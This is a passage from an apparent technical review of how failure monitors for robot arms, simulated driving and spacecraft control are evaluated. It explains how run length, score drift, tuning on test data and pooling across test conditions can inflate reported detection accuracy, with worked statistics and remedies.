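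In failed runs, TWA also rewards early alarms whether or not they had anything to do with the failure, because it counts time from the start of the run and ignores when the failure began. If a robot drops a cup 0.90 of the way through a run, an alarm at 0.85 may be a good warning but scores only 0.15, while an alarm at 0.05 caused by a passing shadow scores 0.95.

### When conditions change after calibration

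Römer and colleagues calibrated every monitor on successful runs in familiar conditions, aiming for false alarms in about 10% of successful runs. They then tested the monitors with and without a change in conditions. Each cell gives the share of successful runs with a false alarm, followed by the share of failures caught.

| Score | Push-T, no change | Simulated arm, altered scenes | Real arm, new objects |
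|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 11% / 38% | 34% / 92% | 13% / 60% |
| logpZO | 13% / 19% | 63% / 99% | 51% / 90% |
| RND-OE | 14% / 15% | 65% / 99% | 60% / 98% |
| ACE | 14% / 23% | 25% / 75% | 15% / 22% |
| STAC | 3% / 13% | 25% / 65% | 17% / 4% |

In Push-T, calibration worked as intended, keeping false alarm rates between 3% and 14%, which is reasonable with 20 calibration runs, but the monitors missed most failures. In the altered scenes, false alarm rates rose to between 25% and 65%. logpZO and RND-OE were affected most, as expected of scores that measure novelty directly. When only the lighting changed, logpZO raised an alarm in every failed run, but also in 73% of successful ones.

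At this threshold, STAC raised alarms in only 4% of the failures on the real arm, but in 17% of the successful runs. The missed failures therefore can't be explained by a high threshold alone, because STAC also ranked the runs poorly.

FAIL-Detect reports a similar problem on a real robot. In simulation, thresholds set under familiar conditions still worked well after the researchers raised a camera by 10 cm in the middle of a run. On the real robot, they crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. With thresholds set under familiar conditions, some monitors then flagged nearly every successful run.

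Xu and colleagues report that the robot was often slow or jerky in these runs even when it finished the task, and suggest that such runs should perhaps count as failures. They may be right, since a robot that wipes up a spill with violent jerks could well be violating a reasonable requirement, in which case an alarm would be correct.

But the tester has to decide this before seeing the scores. In one green-towel test, the robot succeeded in 26 of 50 runs and failed in 24. Suppose a monitor flags all 24 failures and 22 of the 26 successes, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.58. If the tester then watches the 22 flagged successes, finds them clumsy and relabels them as failures, the monitor has caught all 46 failures with no false alarms in the 4 remaining successes. Balanced accuracy rises to 1, although neither the robot nor the monitor has changed. The same procedure would remove every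 false alarm from any monitor, even one that raised alarms at random.

A fair version sets the standard in advance, for example a time limit and a maximum jerk. Someone who can't see the scores applies it to every run, including calibration runs and runs without alarms. If most of the successes after the change fail that standard, the high alarm rate is justified.

Xu and colleagues also tried recalibrating with successful runs from each new setting. This restores the conditions for the guarantee, but the operator has to know that the setting has changed and collect new successful runs before relying on the monitor. That may be impractical when successes are rare, which is when the monitor matters most. With reworded instructions, the simulated arm in the VFD study succeeded in only 6% of runs, so collecting 19 successes would take about 320 attempts.

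### Choosing settings on the test runs

Setting a threshold involves many choices besides α, such as the length of the averaging window and whether the threshold varies with time. Picking whichever combination does best on the test runs makes a monitor look better than it will be in use.

Suppose monitor A has a balanced accuracy of 0.8 on folding and 0.6 on wiping, and monitor B has the reverse. Averaging the best result on each task gives 0.8, but an operator who has to install one monitor for both tasks gets 0.7. The averages of 0.76 and 0.74 for FAIL-Detect also use the best score in each setting, chosen from the test results. They show that some score usually worked fairly well, but a user wouldn't have known in advance which one.

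Chance adds to the problem when tests are small. In a test with 10 failures and 10 successes, a useless score that raises an alarm in half of all runs, regardless of outcome, has a balanced accuracy that varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.11. The best of seven such independent scores will average about 0.65. With 1,000 failures and 1,000 successes, it would average only about 0.515. Real scores are usually correlated, which reduces the effect, but some of the real-robot tests in FAIL-Detect were less balanced than this example. One had only two failures in 20 runs, so catching one more failure would raise balanced accuracy by 0.25.

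FIPER tried 150 combinations of settings for each method, pairing window lengths from 1 to 50 decisions with three kinds of threshold, and used the one with the highest TWA across all the test tasks. Treating every method this way makes the comparison fairer, but choosing settings by their test results probably still raises all the scores. It may also favour methods whose results depend heavily on the settings.

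The later studies are stricter. Römer and colleagues used the same quantile and a constant threshold for every method. In their study, ACE, one of the FIPER monitor's two parts, had a balanced accuracy of 0.55 on Push-T, down from 0.71 in the FIPER study. Losing the tuned settings may explain part of the drop, but the policies and test conditions also differed, so it's unclear how much. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues fixed the window at five decisions for all methods and averaged over ten quantiles, explicitly to avoid picking the best one.

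Known failures can also help set a threshold if later failures are of the same kind. But Dang and colleagues found that tuning image monitors on threats other than those they were tested on brought no overall benefit over tuning on ordinary images. Tuning a threshold on blurred images and scoring it on other blurred images would therefore overstate how well the monitor handles unforeseen problems.

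Control researchers can check for this by choosing the score, window and threshold using some kinds of failure, then reporting recall on a different kind without changing those settings. If recall is much lower on the new kind, the original figure mostly measured how well the monitor detects failures its designers already knew about.

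## Could elapsed time produce the correlation?

Elapsed time can make alarms and failures look related even when the monitor is useless. Failed runs may last longer than successful ones, which gives the monitor more chances to raise an alarm. The monitor's score may also drift upwards during every run, including safe ones, while failures tend to come late. Differences in run length mostly distort tests that score whole runs, while drift distorts tests that compare moments from different points in a run.

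### Longer runs have more chances to trigger an alarm

In tests of robot arms, a successful run usually ends as soon as the robot finishes the task, while a failed run continues until the time limit. In Li and colleagues' tests of a simulated arm, successful runs in familiar scenes took a median of 13 planning steps and failed runs a median of 28.

Suppose a monitor produces random numbers and has a 1% chance of raising an alarm at each step. The chance of at least one alarm in a run is then:

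- 13 steps: 1 − 0.99¹³ = 12%
- 28 steps: 1 − 0.99²⁸ = 25%

The alarms are unrelated to failure, but they appear in twice as many failed runs as successful ones. Ranking the runs by their highest score also makes the monitor look predictive. A failed run and a successful one contain 41 random scores between them, 28 of which are in the failed run. Each score is equally likely to be the highest, so the highest belongs to the failed run 28/41 of the time, which gives a useless monitor an AUROC of 0.68.

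This can affect any study that scores whole episodes, including *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Conformal calibration doesn't solve the problem, because it limits false alarms only in successful runs. If random scores exceed the threshold in 5% of 13-step runs, they will exceed it in about 10% of 28-step runs.

Driving tests can have the opposite problem, because a crash ends a run early. Suppose a safe lap lasts 33 three-second windows and a crashed lap ends after 10. With a 1% chance of an alarm per window, a useless monitor raises an alarm in 28% of safe laps and 10% of crashed ones, and its AUROC is 10/43, or 0.23. Its alarms seem to predict safe laps, and a monitor with some predictive ability could look useless. SelfOracle's rules avoid this by counting windows of equal length instead of laps.

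### Near-perfect results on whole runs

Li and colleagues checked how much run length could distort their results. In 500 runs in familiar scenes, the number of planning steps alone separated the 14 failures from the successes with an AUROC of 1.000. They then evaluated four monitors on the same runs twice, once using the highest moving average of the score over the whole run and once using only the first five planning steps, which every run reached.

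| What the score measures | AUROC, whole run | AUROC, first five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of rewording the instruction | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Effect of altering the camera image | 0.959 | 0.444 |
| Effect of adding noise inside the network | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Change from the previous plan | 1.000 | 0.629 |

Over the first five steps, every confidence interval includes 0.5, although two of these monitors appear to predict failure perfectly when only the whole-run results are considered.

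Run length probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Random scores would reach only about 0.68 on runs of these lengths, so something else must have raised the whole-run figures. The scores may drift upwards late in every run. The robot may also behave oddly after it drops the bowl, in which case the monitor detects the failure, but too late to warn of it. Using only the first five steps removes all these effects, but it also removes any useful warning that comes later.

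Li and colleagues have not checked which published monitors benefit from run length, but they point out that a monitor can do so on any benchmark that stops a run as soon as it succeeds. The earlier test of STAC on the square-nut task may be an example, since STAC's original alarms came later than those of a timer set to twice the average length of a successful run. Such a timer would rarely have interrupted a successful run unless many took that long.

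Monitors trained on failed runs can also learn to track elapsed time. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* trains its alarm to separate all frames of successful runs from the frames of failed runs after the failure onset. Runs in that study end at the goal or the step limit, so some failure frames can come later than the end of the longest successful run. Any input that grows with time would therefore help separate the two groups. The alarm may not rely on such an input, but only a test that holds elapsed time constant could rule it out.

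### Cutting every run to the same length

In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) found the same problem in metrics that grade recorded demonstrations before a robot learns from them. The test used 80 recordings of a simulated arm carrying a bowl to a plate. In 64 of them, Bedi made the gripper open too early and drop the bowl. The arm then kept moving until the 500-step limit, while the 16 successful recordings ended after about 325 steps.

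Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, the length of the shortest success, and recalculated each AUROC. By that point the gripper had opened in 91% of the defective recordings, so most of the evidence of the defect remained.

| Metric | AUROC, full recordings | AUROC, cut to 324 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the path | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Unusual actions (isolation forest) | 1.000 | 0.440 |
| Distance from the most similar clean recordings | 1.000 | 0.712 |
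| Similarity to the average clean path | 1.000 | 0.638 |
| Smoothness of movement | 0.979 | 0.447 |
| Time at which the gripper first opens | 0.957 | 0.804 |
| Low variation in the actions | 0.000 | 0.280 |

The gripper metric performed best, as expected, because the defect is opening the gripper early. Variation had an AUROC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair in the wrong order, which shows that run length can also lower a metric's score. With only 16 successes, a metric unrelated to the defect would score between about 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of such tests, so the 0.638 for similarity to the average path could also be due to chance.

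Cutting the recordings short removed little useful data in this test because the successful runs all took almost the same time. If the fastest success took 60 steps and the slowest took 300, cutting every run to 60 steps would remove most of the period in which a monitor could give a warning.

### Comparing only the runs that are still going

To test later warnings without giving away the length of the run, Li and colleagues borrowed a method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event such as death to occur. At each planning step t, they:

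1. keep only the runs still going at step t, called the *risk set*;
2. score each of these runs using only what the monitor has recorded up to step t;
3. calculate the AUROC between the runs that will eventually fail and those that will eventually succeed.

This gives a separate AUROC for each step. Elapsed time alone would score exactly 0.5 at every step, because all the runs in a risk set have lasted equally long, so every pair is tied.

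They applied this method to the 500 runs with an extra mug in the scene, of which 51 failed. From step 1 to step 7, the effect of rewording the instruction had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.620, while the other three scores were no better than chance. Those three became informative from about step 8, and by about step 12 the effect of noise inside the network and the change from the previous plan had overtaken rewording, reaching 0.70 to 0.79.

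The rewording score is weak but available immediately, since it needs only one image and several versions of the instruction. The change from the previous plan can't be calculated until the robot has made a second plan. A warning at step 1 leaves the whole run to respond to it, but by step 12 a typical successful run is nearly over.

The early result warrants some caution. The confidence interval excludes 0.5 at all seven steps, but nearly the same runs appear at each step, so these aren't seven independent confirmations. Li and colleagues also didn't correct for testing four scores at seven steps. They tested one policy under one change of scene and don't claim that the result holds more generally.

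The late results have a different weakness, *survivor bias*. The successful runs still going at a late step are the slow ones, which may differ from the rest. Li and colleagues report that their late risk sets contain only 85 to 175 runs. The 51 failed runs averaged exactly 28 planning steps (1,428 in total), so they evidently all lasted until the limit. That leaves 34 to 124 of the 449 successes for comparison. In some of these, the robot may have missed the bowl at first and tried again.

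An AUROC that rises from 0.50 to 0.75 may therefore reflect a change in which runs remain, a more informative score, or both. A tester can separate these explanations by using the same runs at both steps. For example, they could calculate the AUROC at step 5 for only the runs still going at step 12. If it is already 0.75, the score did not become more informative between the two steps.

Stronger early predictions seem possible. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested a monitor on 1,400 simulated runs with altered scenes or instructions, 649 of which failed. After 60 of a possible 220 actions, the monitor's AUROC was 0.850. It was 0.791 without the policy's internal features, which the monitor averages over the run so far. Elapsed time can't explain either figure, because each compares runs at the same point. However, the monitor learned from failed runs, and one of its inputs is the kind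 of change it detects in the first image and instruction. Some kinds of change cause far more failures than others, so part of the AUROC may come from recognising the test condition.

### Scores that drift during every run

A score can rise over time even when all runs are the same length. This matters if the tester compares moments after a fault, or just before a crash, with earlier moments of normal operation.

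Researchers who look for anomalies in sensor readings and other time series have met a similar problem, which *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) calls "run-to-failure bias". In a widely used set of recordings from Yahoo, many anomalies come near the end of a recording, probably because recording often stops once a system has failed. An algorithm that just flags the last point therefore has an excellent chance of being right. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) suggests the bias may be part of the anomaly detection problem itself, because systems are more likely to run normally and then fail than the reverse.

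A monitor may raise more alarms late in a run even if its designers didn't intend it to. A learned model's errors often grow towards the end of a run or when a robot touches something, even when nothing is wrong. If failures also come late, alarms and failures will be correlated.

Mittag and colleagues measured this drift in their spacecraft benchmark, where each fault begins at step 166. In their *null test*, they take fault-free runs, label every step from 166 onwards as faulty, and calculate the AUROC. A score that doesn't drift should have an AUROC of about 0.5.

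Most of their eight detectors failed this test. The worst was the Lyapunov detector, which measures how quickly the craft's path moves away from the most similar path in the training data. Its AUROC was 0.812 on runs with no faults. Five others had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. The scores of the remaining two, the autoencoder (AUROC 0.457) and kernel density estimation (0.376), tended to fall with time.

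With real faults, the Lyapunov detector had an AUROC of 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared the steps after the fault with the steps before it. One simple correction subtracts the null result and adds back 0.5:

0.901 − 0.812 + 0.5 = 0.589

They use this only as a rough diagnostic, because AUROCs aren't additive. A detector with a null result of 0.8 could separate faulty from clean steps perfectly and still get a corrected score of only 0.7.

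Their main results use a *matched-time comparison* instead. For every faulty run, they record a clean run that starts from the same random seed. They compare the detector's scores after step 166 in the faulty run with its scores from the same steps in the clean run. A detector that only counted steps would produce the same scores in both runs and get an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The Lyapunov detector's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, so nearly all its apparent success came from drift. PEDM, an ensemble of learned dynamics models, fell only from 0.935 to 0.874 and remained the best of the eight detectors.

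Matching can also hide a real response. Although the two runs cover the same steps, the AUROC pools the scores from each run, so it also compares a faulty score from step 200 with a clean one from step 400. Suppose a score rises by one point per step in every run, and a fault adds ten points. The faulty run then scores higher than the clean run at every step, but the pooled AUROC is only about 0.53. Subtracting the average clean score for each step before calculating the AUROC would raise it to 1. A low matched-time AUROC therefore means the raw score is a poor guide to faults, but a version corrected for drift might do better.

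### A gain of 0.09 that shrank to 0.01

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) applied the same tests to 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies per task. The tasks include the spacecraft landing, three running or walking robots and a simplified Breakout video game. The main results cover four kinds of fault, whose severity the researchers set without looking at any detector's scores.

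The paper introduces a detector called ACTI, which uses two learned models. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the current state from the next state and action. ACTI takes the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods for what actually happened. It then measures how far this difference is from its usual value at that time step in clean runs, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

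The researchers also tested a version that uses only the states, to see whether including the actions helps. In a pilot study that compared different moments within the same run, including the actions seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09. In the main study, which used matched-time comparison, the gain was 0.010 (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.011).

The null test suggests that drift contributed to that reduction, though it may not explain all of it, because the pilot also used only a single policy. Eight of the 15 detectors reliably separated late steps from early ones in clean runs. The eight included ACTI but not the version without actions, so a comparison within runs would have favoured ACTI.

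Matching by time didn't remove the real signal. The researchers divided each pair of faulty and clean runs into blocks of 25 steps and randomly swapped the "faulty" and "clean" labels within blocks. They repeated the swapping 1,000 times to find the AUROC the detectors would get by chance. With the correct labels, all 15 detectors did better than chance, including the eight that had failed the null test, so a detector's score can evidently drift and still contain useful information.

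Correcting for drift also improved ACTI. When the researchers compared each reading with the usual clean value for that time step, instead of one value for the whole run, the AUROC rose by 0.009 and alarms came about 16 steps sooner. Averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC more, by 0.040, but delayed alarms by about four steps.

ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the 15 detectors, at 0.958 compared with 0.917 for PEDM. The paper's new idea was to compare forward and backward predictions, but a version with only the forward model showed no significant difference in AUROC and raised its alarms about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version.

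### What a clean twin can't control for

Both studies measure how well a detector recognises an injected fault, so neither shows whether its alarms predict crashes. But a tester with a log of crashes can adapt the null test. If the crashes came at steps 210, 340 and 400, the tester labels the periods just before those steps as "pre-crash" in the safe runs. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 on these false labels would mean the score tends to be higher at those times even when no crash follows. The tester can then compare the real pre-crash scores with scores at the same steps from safe runs that are still going.

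Even when a clean twin exists, it stops being a close match once the fault changes what the policy does. The five faults in the spacecraft benchmark that alter only the recording avoid this problem, but a stuck engine control sends the two craft along different paths. By step 300 the clean craft might be on the ground while the faulty one is still descending. A detector that gives higher scores in flight than on the ground would then be credited with detecting the fault, even if the late descent looked ordinary. Mittag and colleagues include such consequences on purpose because the fault caused them, so they control for time but not for the stage of the task.

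Robot arms have the same difficulty because changed conditions can slow them down. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a constant threshold for this reason. If a robot takes twice as long to reach a cup in dim light, its reading at step 50 comes from the approach, while the calibration readings at that step may come from the grasp. A tester can instead compare runs by stage, for example at the first grasp. This also has a drawback, because it hides the delay, which may itself be a sign of trouble.

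### What does the monitor add to a clock?

A predictor is legitimate if an operator could have used it when the alarm sounded. The time elapsed so far qualifies, but the final length of a run doesn't, because nobody knows at step 5 whether a run will last 13 steps or 28. If a robot usually finishes in 13 steps and is still working at step 20, something has probably gone wrong. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, getting stuck or making no progress accounted for 24.5% of one policy's failures and 30.2% of another's in the same kind of test. Some dangers also grow with time, as when a battery runs down or brakes overheat.

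Of Li and colleagues' 500 runs with the extra mug, 51 failed, or about 10%. Their smallest late risk set contained 85 runs, including all 51 that failed, or 60%. An operator who knew these figures could use elapsed time, without any monitor, to raise the estimated risk of failure from 10% to 60%.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) builds time into its measure of performance by treating the time limit as a failure detector. It scales time in each run from 0 to 1 and gives every missed failure a detection time of 1, because the limit would reveal the failure anyway. A monitor then gets credit only for alarms that come before the limit, and the measure weighs this gain against precision. This avoids having to decide exactly when a failure began, which is hard if the robot can retry.

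The time limit is an easy baseline to beat. In Li and colleagues' test, a timer set to step 20 would have caught all 51 failures at a detection time of 20/28, or 0.71. Its only false alarms would have been in successful runs that took at least 20 steps. A fairer baseline is a timer set to give the same false alarm rate as the monitor. If the monitor doesn't catch more failures than this timer or catch them sooner, the timer is the better choice because it takes almost no computation.

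A monitor could lose to the timer and still be worth adding to it. To find out, a tester can fit a logistic regression to the runs still going at each step:

log-odds of eventual failure at step t = aₜ + b × score at step t

The constant aₜ has a separate value for each step, so it captures everything that can be predicted from elapsed time alone. The coefficient b measures what the score adds to that prediction. If few episodes reach the late steps, a smooth curve for aₜ will be more reliable than separate values. The tester should fit the model on some episodes and check on others whether including the score improves the predictions. The tester should compute the confidence interval for b by resampling whole episodes.

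A monitor adds information to a clock if its alarms change the estimated chance of failure. In the late risk set of 85 runs, the clock alone gives a 60% chance of failure, or odds of 1.5. Suppose the monitor has raised an alarm in half of the runs that will fail and a quarter of those that will succeed. An alarm then doubles the odds to 3, and the chance of failure rises to 75%. If the monitor has instead raised an alarm in half of each group, the chance stays at 60%, even if the monitor had an AUROC of 1.000 on whole runs.

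## Could differences between test conditions produce the correlation?

A monitor can appear to predict crashes when it only detects the conditions in which most of them happen. Suppose a car drives 100 laps in sunshine and crashes in 2 of them, then drives 100 laps in rain and crashes in 40. The monitor detects only rain, so it raises an alarm on every rainy lap and no others.

| | Crashed | Safe |
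|---|---|---|
| **Rain, alarm** | 40 | 60 |
| **Sunshine, no alarm** | 2 | 98 |

The monitor has a recall of 40/42 (95%), a false alarm rate of 60/158 (38%), and an AUROC of 0.79 across all 200 laps. But all rainy laps get one score and all sunny laps get another, so within either condition the scores can't distinguish laps that end in a crash from laps that don't, and the AUROC is 0.5. The overall AUROC is higher only because it also compares crashes in the rain with safe laps in the sun.

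The result looks even better if the tester takes the safe cases only from sunny laps. This excludes the safe rainy laps, where the 60 false alarms occurred, so the detector has a recall of 100% on the rainy crashes, no false alarms and an AUROC of 1.

Pooling can also rank monitors in the wrong order. Another monitor might respond to bad steering but not to the weather, with an AUROC of 0.75 in rain, in sunshine and overall. The pooled figures would rank it below the rain detector, although only the steering monitor can warn a driver about a particular lap.

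### Comparing runs from the same condition

The most direct remedy is to compare each failed run only with successful runs from the same condition. If condition c has F_c failures, S_c successes and an AUROC of A_c, the combined figure is

within-condition AUROC = Σ(F_c × S_c × A_c) / Σ(F_c × S_c)

In the example, 2,400 of the 2,596 usable pairs come from rainy laps, so the combined figure mostly describes those laps. The figure for each condition is also worth reporting separately.

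The gap between pooled and within-condition results can be very large. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) measured it for AI agents that carry out programming tasks. These agents don't control anything physical, but the statistical problem is the same. A predictor that used each task's difficulty, but no data from the current run, had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and exactly 0.5 within tasks. Predictors that used the agent's behavior during the run had pooled AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.75, but only 0.50 to 0.54 within tasks. A predictor that used only the identity of the AI model had a pooled AUROC of 0.568, so mixing runs from good and bad policies can also create a false association, though it was small here.

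In several recent robotics studies, results vary widely from task to task. FIPER's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing a chair. *VLA-FAIL* combines two scores, one that works well when the robot makes rapid, jerky movements and another that tends to catch more failures when the robot keeps repeating an action. Each score does well on some tasks, but only the combination is reliable across tasks.

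Dividing a log by condition leaves fewer failures in each part. In FIPER's sorting task, 11 of the 100 runs in familiar conditions failed. With so few failures, a useless score would have an AUROC between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of tests. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* also reports few attempts on a physical robot, with 11 failures and 8 successes at one task and 14 failures and 8 successes at another. One version of its monitor had AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.60 on these tasks, and both intervals included 0.5.

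The researchers checked whether small samples explained the difference between simulation and the real robot by drawing equally small samples from simulated runs. The median AUROC in simulation was still between 0.86 and 1.00. They attribute the difference to when the recordings stopped. An operator ended each failing attempt on the real robot about two seconds after the failure began, so the monitor had much less of each failure to detect. A difference between two test settings can therefore reflect when the recording stopped as well as how hard the failures are to predict.

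### Pairing runs from the same start

Conditions can vary within a category such as "rain", since one lap may start on a harder bend or in heavier rain than another. A tester using a simulator can control for this by starting several runs from exactly the same state. Many robot policies choose actions partly at random, so the same start can lead to both successes and failures. Comparing those runs holds the road, weather and layout constant. If the policy and simulator are both deterministic, the tester has to add small disturbances to get different outcomes.

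The spacecraft benchmark pairs faulty runs with clean twins because Mittag and colleagues want the detector to find the fault itself. Testing whether an alarm predicts a crash requires pairs in which both runs have the same fault but only one crashes.

Some starts will always lead to failure or always to success, so they provide no pairs. The tester can still use them to see how often the starting conditions alone decide the outcome.

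### What does the monitor add to the condition?

Li and colleagues use run length as a baseline that every monitor has to beat. A tester can also use the test condition as a baseline, by raising an alarm at the start of every run in the harder condition and in no others.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* doesn't report this baseline, but it gives the run counts and success rates needed to calculate it for the three simulated tasks. In the sorting task, 11 of 100 familiar runs and 129 of 300 altered runs failed. Flagging every altered run would catch 129 of the 140 failures (0.92) and raise false alarms in 171 of the 260 successes (0.66), giving a balanced accuracy of 0.63.

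| Task | Condition alone | FIPER, balanced accuracy | FIPER, timestep-wise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Stacking | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Push-T | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Alarms based on the test condition alone have equal balanced and timestep-wise accuracy because they come at the first step and lose no credit for lateness. In sorting, FIPER's balanced accuracy is barely higher than theirs, and its timestep-wise accuracy is clearly lower. In the other two tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy is much higher, but its alarms come so late that it loses most or all of that advantage in timestep-wise accuracy.

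The baseline uses labels that an operator wouldn't have, so it is not a practical monitor. It is also rather crude, because the altered runs include different block sizes and target positions, and some are presumably harder than others. A monitor could beat the baseline by detecting the hardest alterations, without measuring how a particular run was going.

A monitor that detected only changes in conditions would score successful runs in altered conditions higher than failed runs in familiar ones. On average, both of FIPER's scores were higher for the failed runs, which is good evidence that they respond to more than the change in conditions. But the averages don't show how often an individual failed run would score higher than an individual successful one.

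### Holding out whole tasks and kinds of fault

Monitors trained on failures can also learn which tasks the policy usually fails. If the same tasks appear in training and testing, the monitor may recognise the kitchen scene in which the robot always drops the pan. Splitting the runs at random doesn't prevent this. The tester has to keep every run of some tasks out of training, along with whole families of faults, such as all camera faults.

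*FIERCE* (2026) trains robot policies with feedback on their progress and failures, and tests its failure detector on three sets of tasks that were absent from the detector's training. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.807 for another monitor, which shows that it doesn't rely only on remembering particular tasks. But a monitor might still give an unfamiliar task high scores because the task looks difficult in the first image, so the tester should also compare runs within each held-out task. The AUROC also uses the highest score in each run, which can be higher just because the run is longer.

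### When recognising the conditions is enough

The rain detector in the first example is still useful to someone who doesn't know that it is raining. The chance of a crash is 40% when the detector raises an alarm and 2% when it doesn't. If a driver took over on every rainy lap and never crashed, the alarms would prevent 40 crashes and cause 60 unnecessary takeovers.

But a cheap rain sensor would work just as well, so the monitor is worth having only for conditions that are harder to notice. In FIPER's rope-folding task, the researchers sometimes twisted the rope about its own axis. The twisted rope looked normal until the robot laid down one end and the rope sprang back. A monitor that detected the twist would give the operator new information, even if it couldn't predict which twisted ropes the robot would manage to fold.

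A monitor that detects conditions becomes less useful when conditions stop varying or the policy improves. If a car drove in the rain all day, the alarm would never turn off. If engineers retrained the policy so that it also crashed on only 2% of rainy laps, the monitor would raise as many alarms as before, and 98% of them would be false.

### A comparison of four driving monitors

In 2024, Grewal and colleagues compared ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout with two earlier monitors, SelfOracle and ThirdEye. ThirdEye scores changes in a map of the image regions that influence the steering. The driving networks were all versions of DAVE-2, which was small even for the time. The study is now mostly of historical interest, but its design shows how hard it can be to tell whether a monitor is predicting crashes or detecting test conditions.

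The 265 failures came from three existing benchmarks of recorded simulations:

- **Extreme weather** has 21 laps with darkness, rain, snow, fog or a combination of these.
- **Moderate weather** has 30 laps with milder rain, fog or snow and no strong changes in light.
- **Mutants** has laps driven in sunshine by deliberately faulty networks.

The table gives each monitor's recall-weighted F₃ score, multiplied by 100, at one, two and three seconds before failure.

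| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 / 87 / 87 | 100 / 97 / 70 | 100 / 96 / 82 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 70 | 100 / 97 / 82 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 69 / 73 / 71 | 80 / 69 / 51 | 94 / 93 / 84 |
| SelfOracle | 96 / 93 / 86 | 89 / 83 / 57 | 81 / 50 / 41 |
| ThirdEye | 65 / 66 / 66 | 54 / 47 / 40 | 87 / 86 / 80 |

The ensembles did best overall, and an ensemble of five networks took only 2.5 milliseconds per image. In extreme weather, the ensemble of 50 caught every failure with no false alarms. How to interpret that result depends on where the safe cases came from.

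#### Safe cases from sunny laps

Grewal and colleagues say in their method description that they counted false alarms and correct silences in normal, sunny runs, but in their results they say that they measured precision in anomalous conditions.

A rough calculation suggests that the comparison used the sunny runs. A sunny lap contains about 5,500 images, or around 460 one-second windows at 12 images per second. The dropout threshold should raise false alarms in 1% of these windows, or four to five per lap. The recorded laps average three or four failures each. If each lap was compared with one sunny lap, precision should be about 43%, and the reported average one second before failure is 39%. The ensembles' stricter threshold should give about 88%, and the reported figures are 81% for 5 networks and 100% for 50.

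SelfOracle's results suggest the same. Its precision in extreme weather was 72% here, but 33% for DAVE-2 in the 2019 test, which took its safe cases from driving in altered conditions. The thresholds and windows also changed between the studies, so only the original counts could answer the question.

If the safe cases came from sunny laps, the ensemble's perfect precision means that it raised no alarms in sunshine. It may have raised alarms throughout every safe stretch of snow, and this test wouldn't count them as false alarms. A perfect snow detector would get the same result on the snowy laps. The tester could check for such false alarms by scoring the safe parts of the bad-weather laps, which are already in the recordings.

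#### A different threshold for each monitor

Grewal and colleagues tried five thresholds, meant to allow false alarms in 0.001% to 5% of normal windows. They reported each monitor at its best threshold, which was 5% for ThirdEye, 1% for SelfOracle and dropout, and 0.1% for the ensembles. ThirdEye's threshold should therefore produce about 50 times as many false alarms in normal driving as the ensembles', which explains part of the difference in precision.

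The thresholds were chosen using the same failures that appear in the results, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high. The ensembles did well at every threshold, so their lead doesn't seem to depend on this choice. Dropout was more sensitive to the threshold and did worse at the stricter settings.

#### One network crashed and others supplied the uncertainty

Grewal and colleagues could use the original driving networks for SelfOracle and ThirdEye, but they had to retrain DAVE-2 for the ensembles and dropout. The retrained networks all drove safely in sunshine. The researchers then calculated these networks' uncertainty on images recorded while a different network was driving.

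An ensemble might therefore disagree about a snowy bend that its own networks would have driven around safely. The mismatch matters most for the mutants. When a faulty network steers towards the verge, the camera records an unusual view, and healthy networks may disagree about how to recover. Their disagreement can be a useful warning, but it doesn't measure the faulty network's uncertainty.

The paper interprets dropout's good results on the mutants as evidence that dropout captures uncertainty inside the model. This design can't support that conclusion, because the dropout network didn't have the fault. The design also has a practical problem, because engineers who had five networks without the fault would presumably use one of them to drive.

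Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues avoided the mismatch when they tested CoMP by recording runs with the policy they wanted to monitor and deriving CoMP's score from that policy's own weights. For an ensemble, a tester could train every copy with the same defect, such as the same gap in the training data, and let one copy drive.

#### Faulty networks in sunshine

The mutants provide a partial control for weather, because both the failures and the safe cases come from sunny laps. SelfOracle's average F₃ falls from 92 in extreme weather to 57 on the mutants, so much of its success in bad weather probably came from detecting the weather. The ensembles average between 93 and 95 on the mutants, and weather can't explain those results.

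SelfOracle's recall on the mutants also falls from 82% one second before failure to 41% three seconds before. It may have been reacting partly to the view as the car approached the edge of the road, in which case many of its alarms would come too late for a driver to respond. The recall of the ensemble of 50 falls less, from 100% to 81%.

The control is only partial because a healthy network drove the safe laps, while faulty ones drove the laps with failures. A monitor could do well by detecting that a faulty network weaves, even if the network weaves just as much on stretches that end safely. As with the weather, the tester could check for this by taking safe cases from the faulty networks' laps. If the ensembles still did well, that would be much stronger evidence that they predict failures.

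### Choosing which tasks to test

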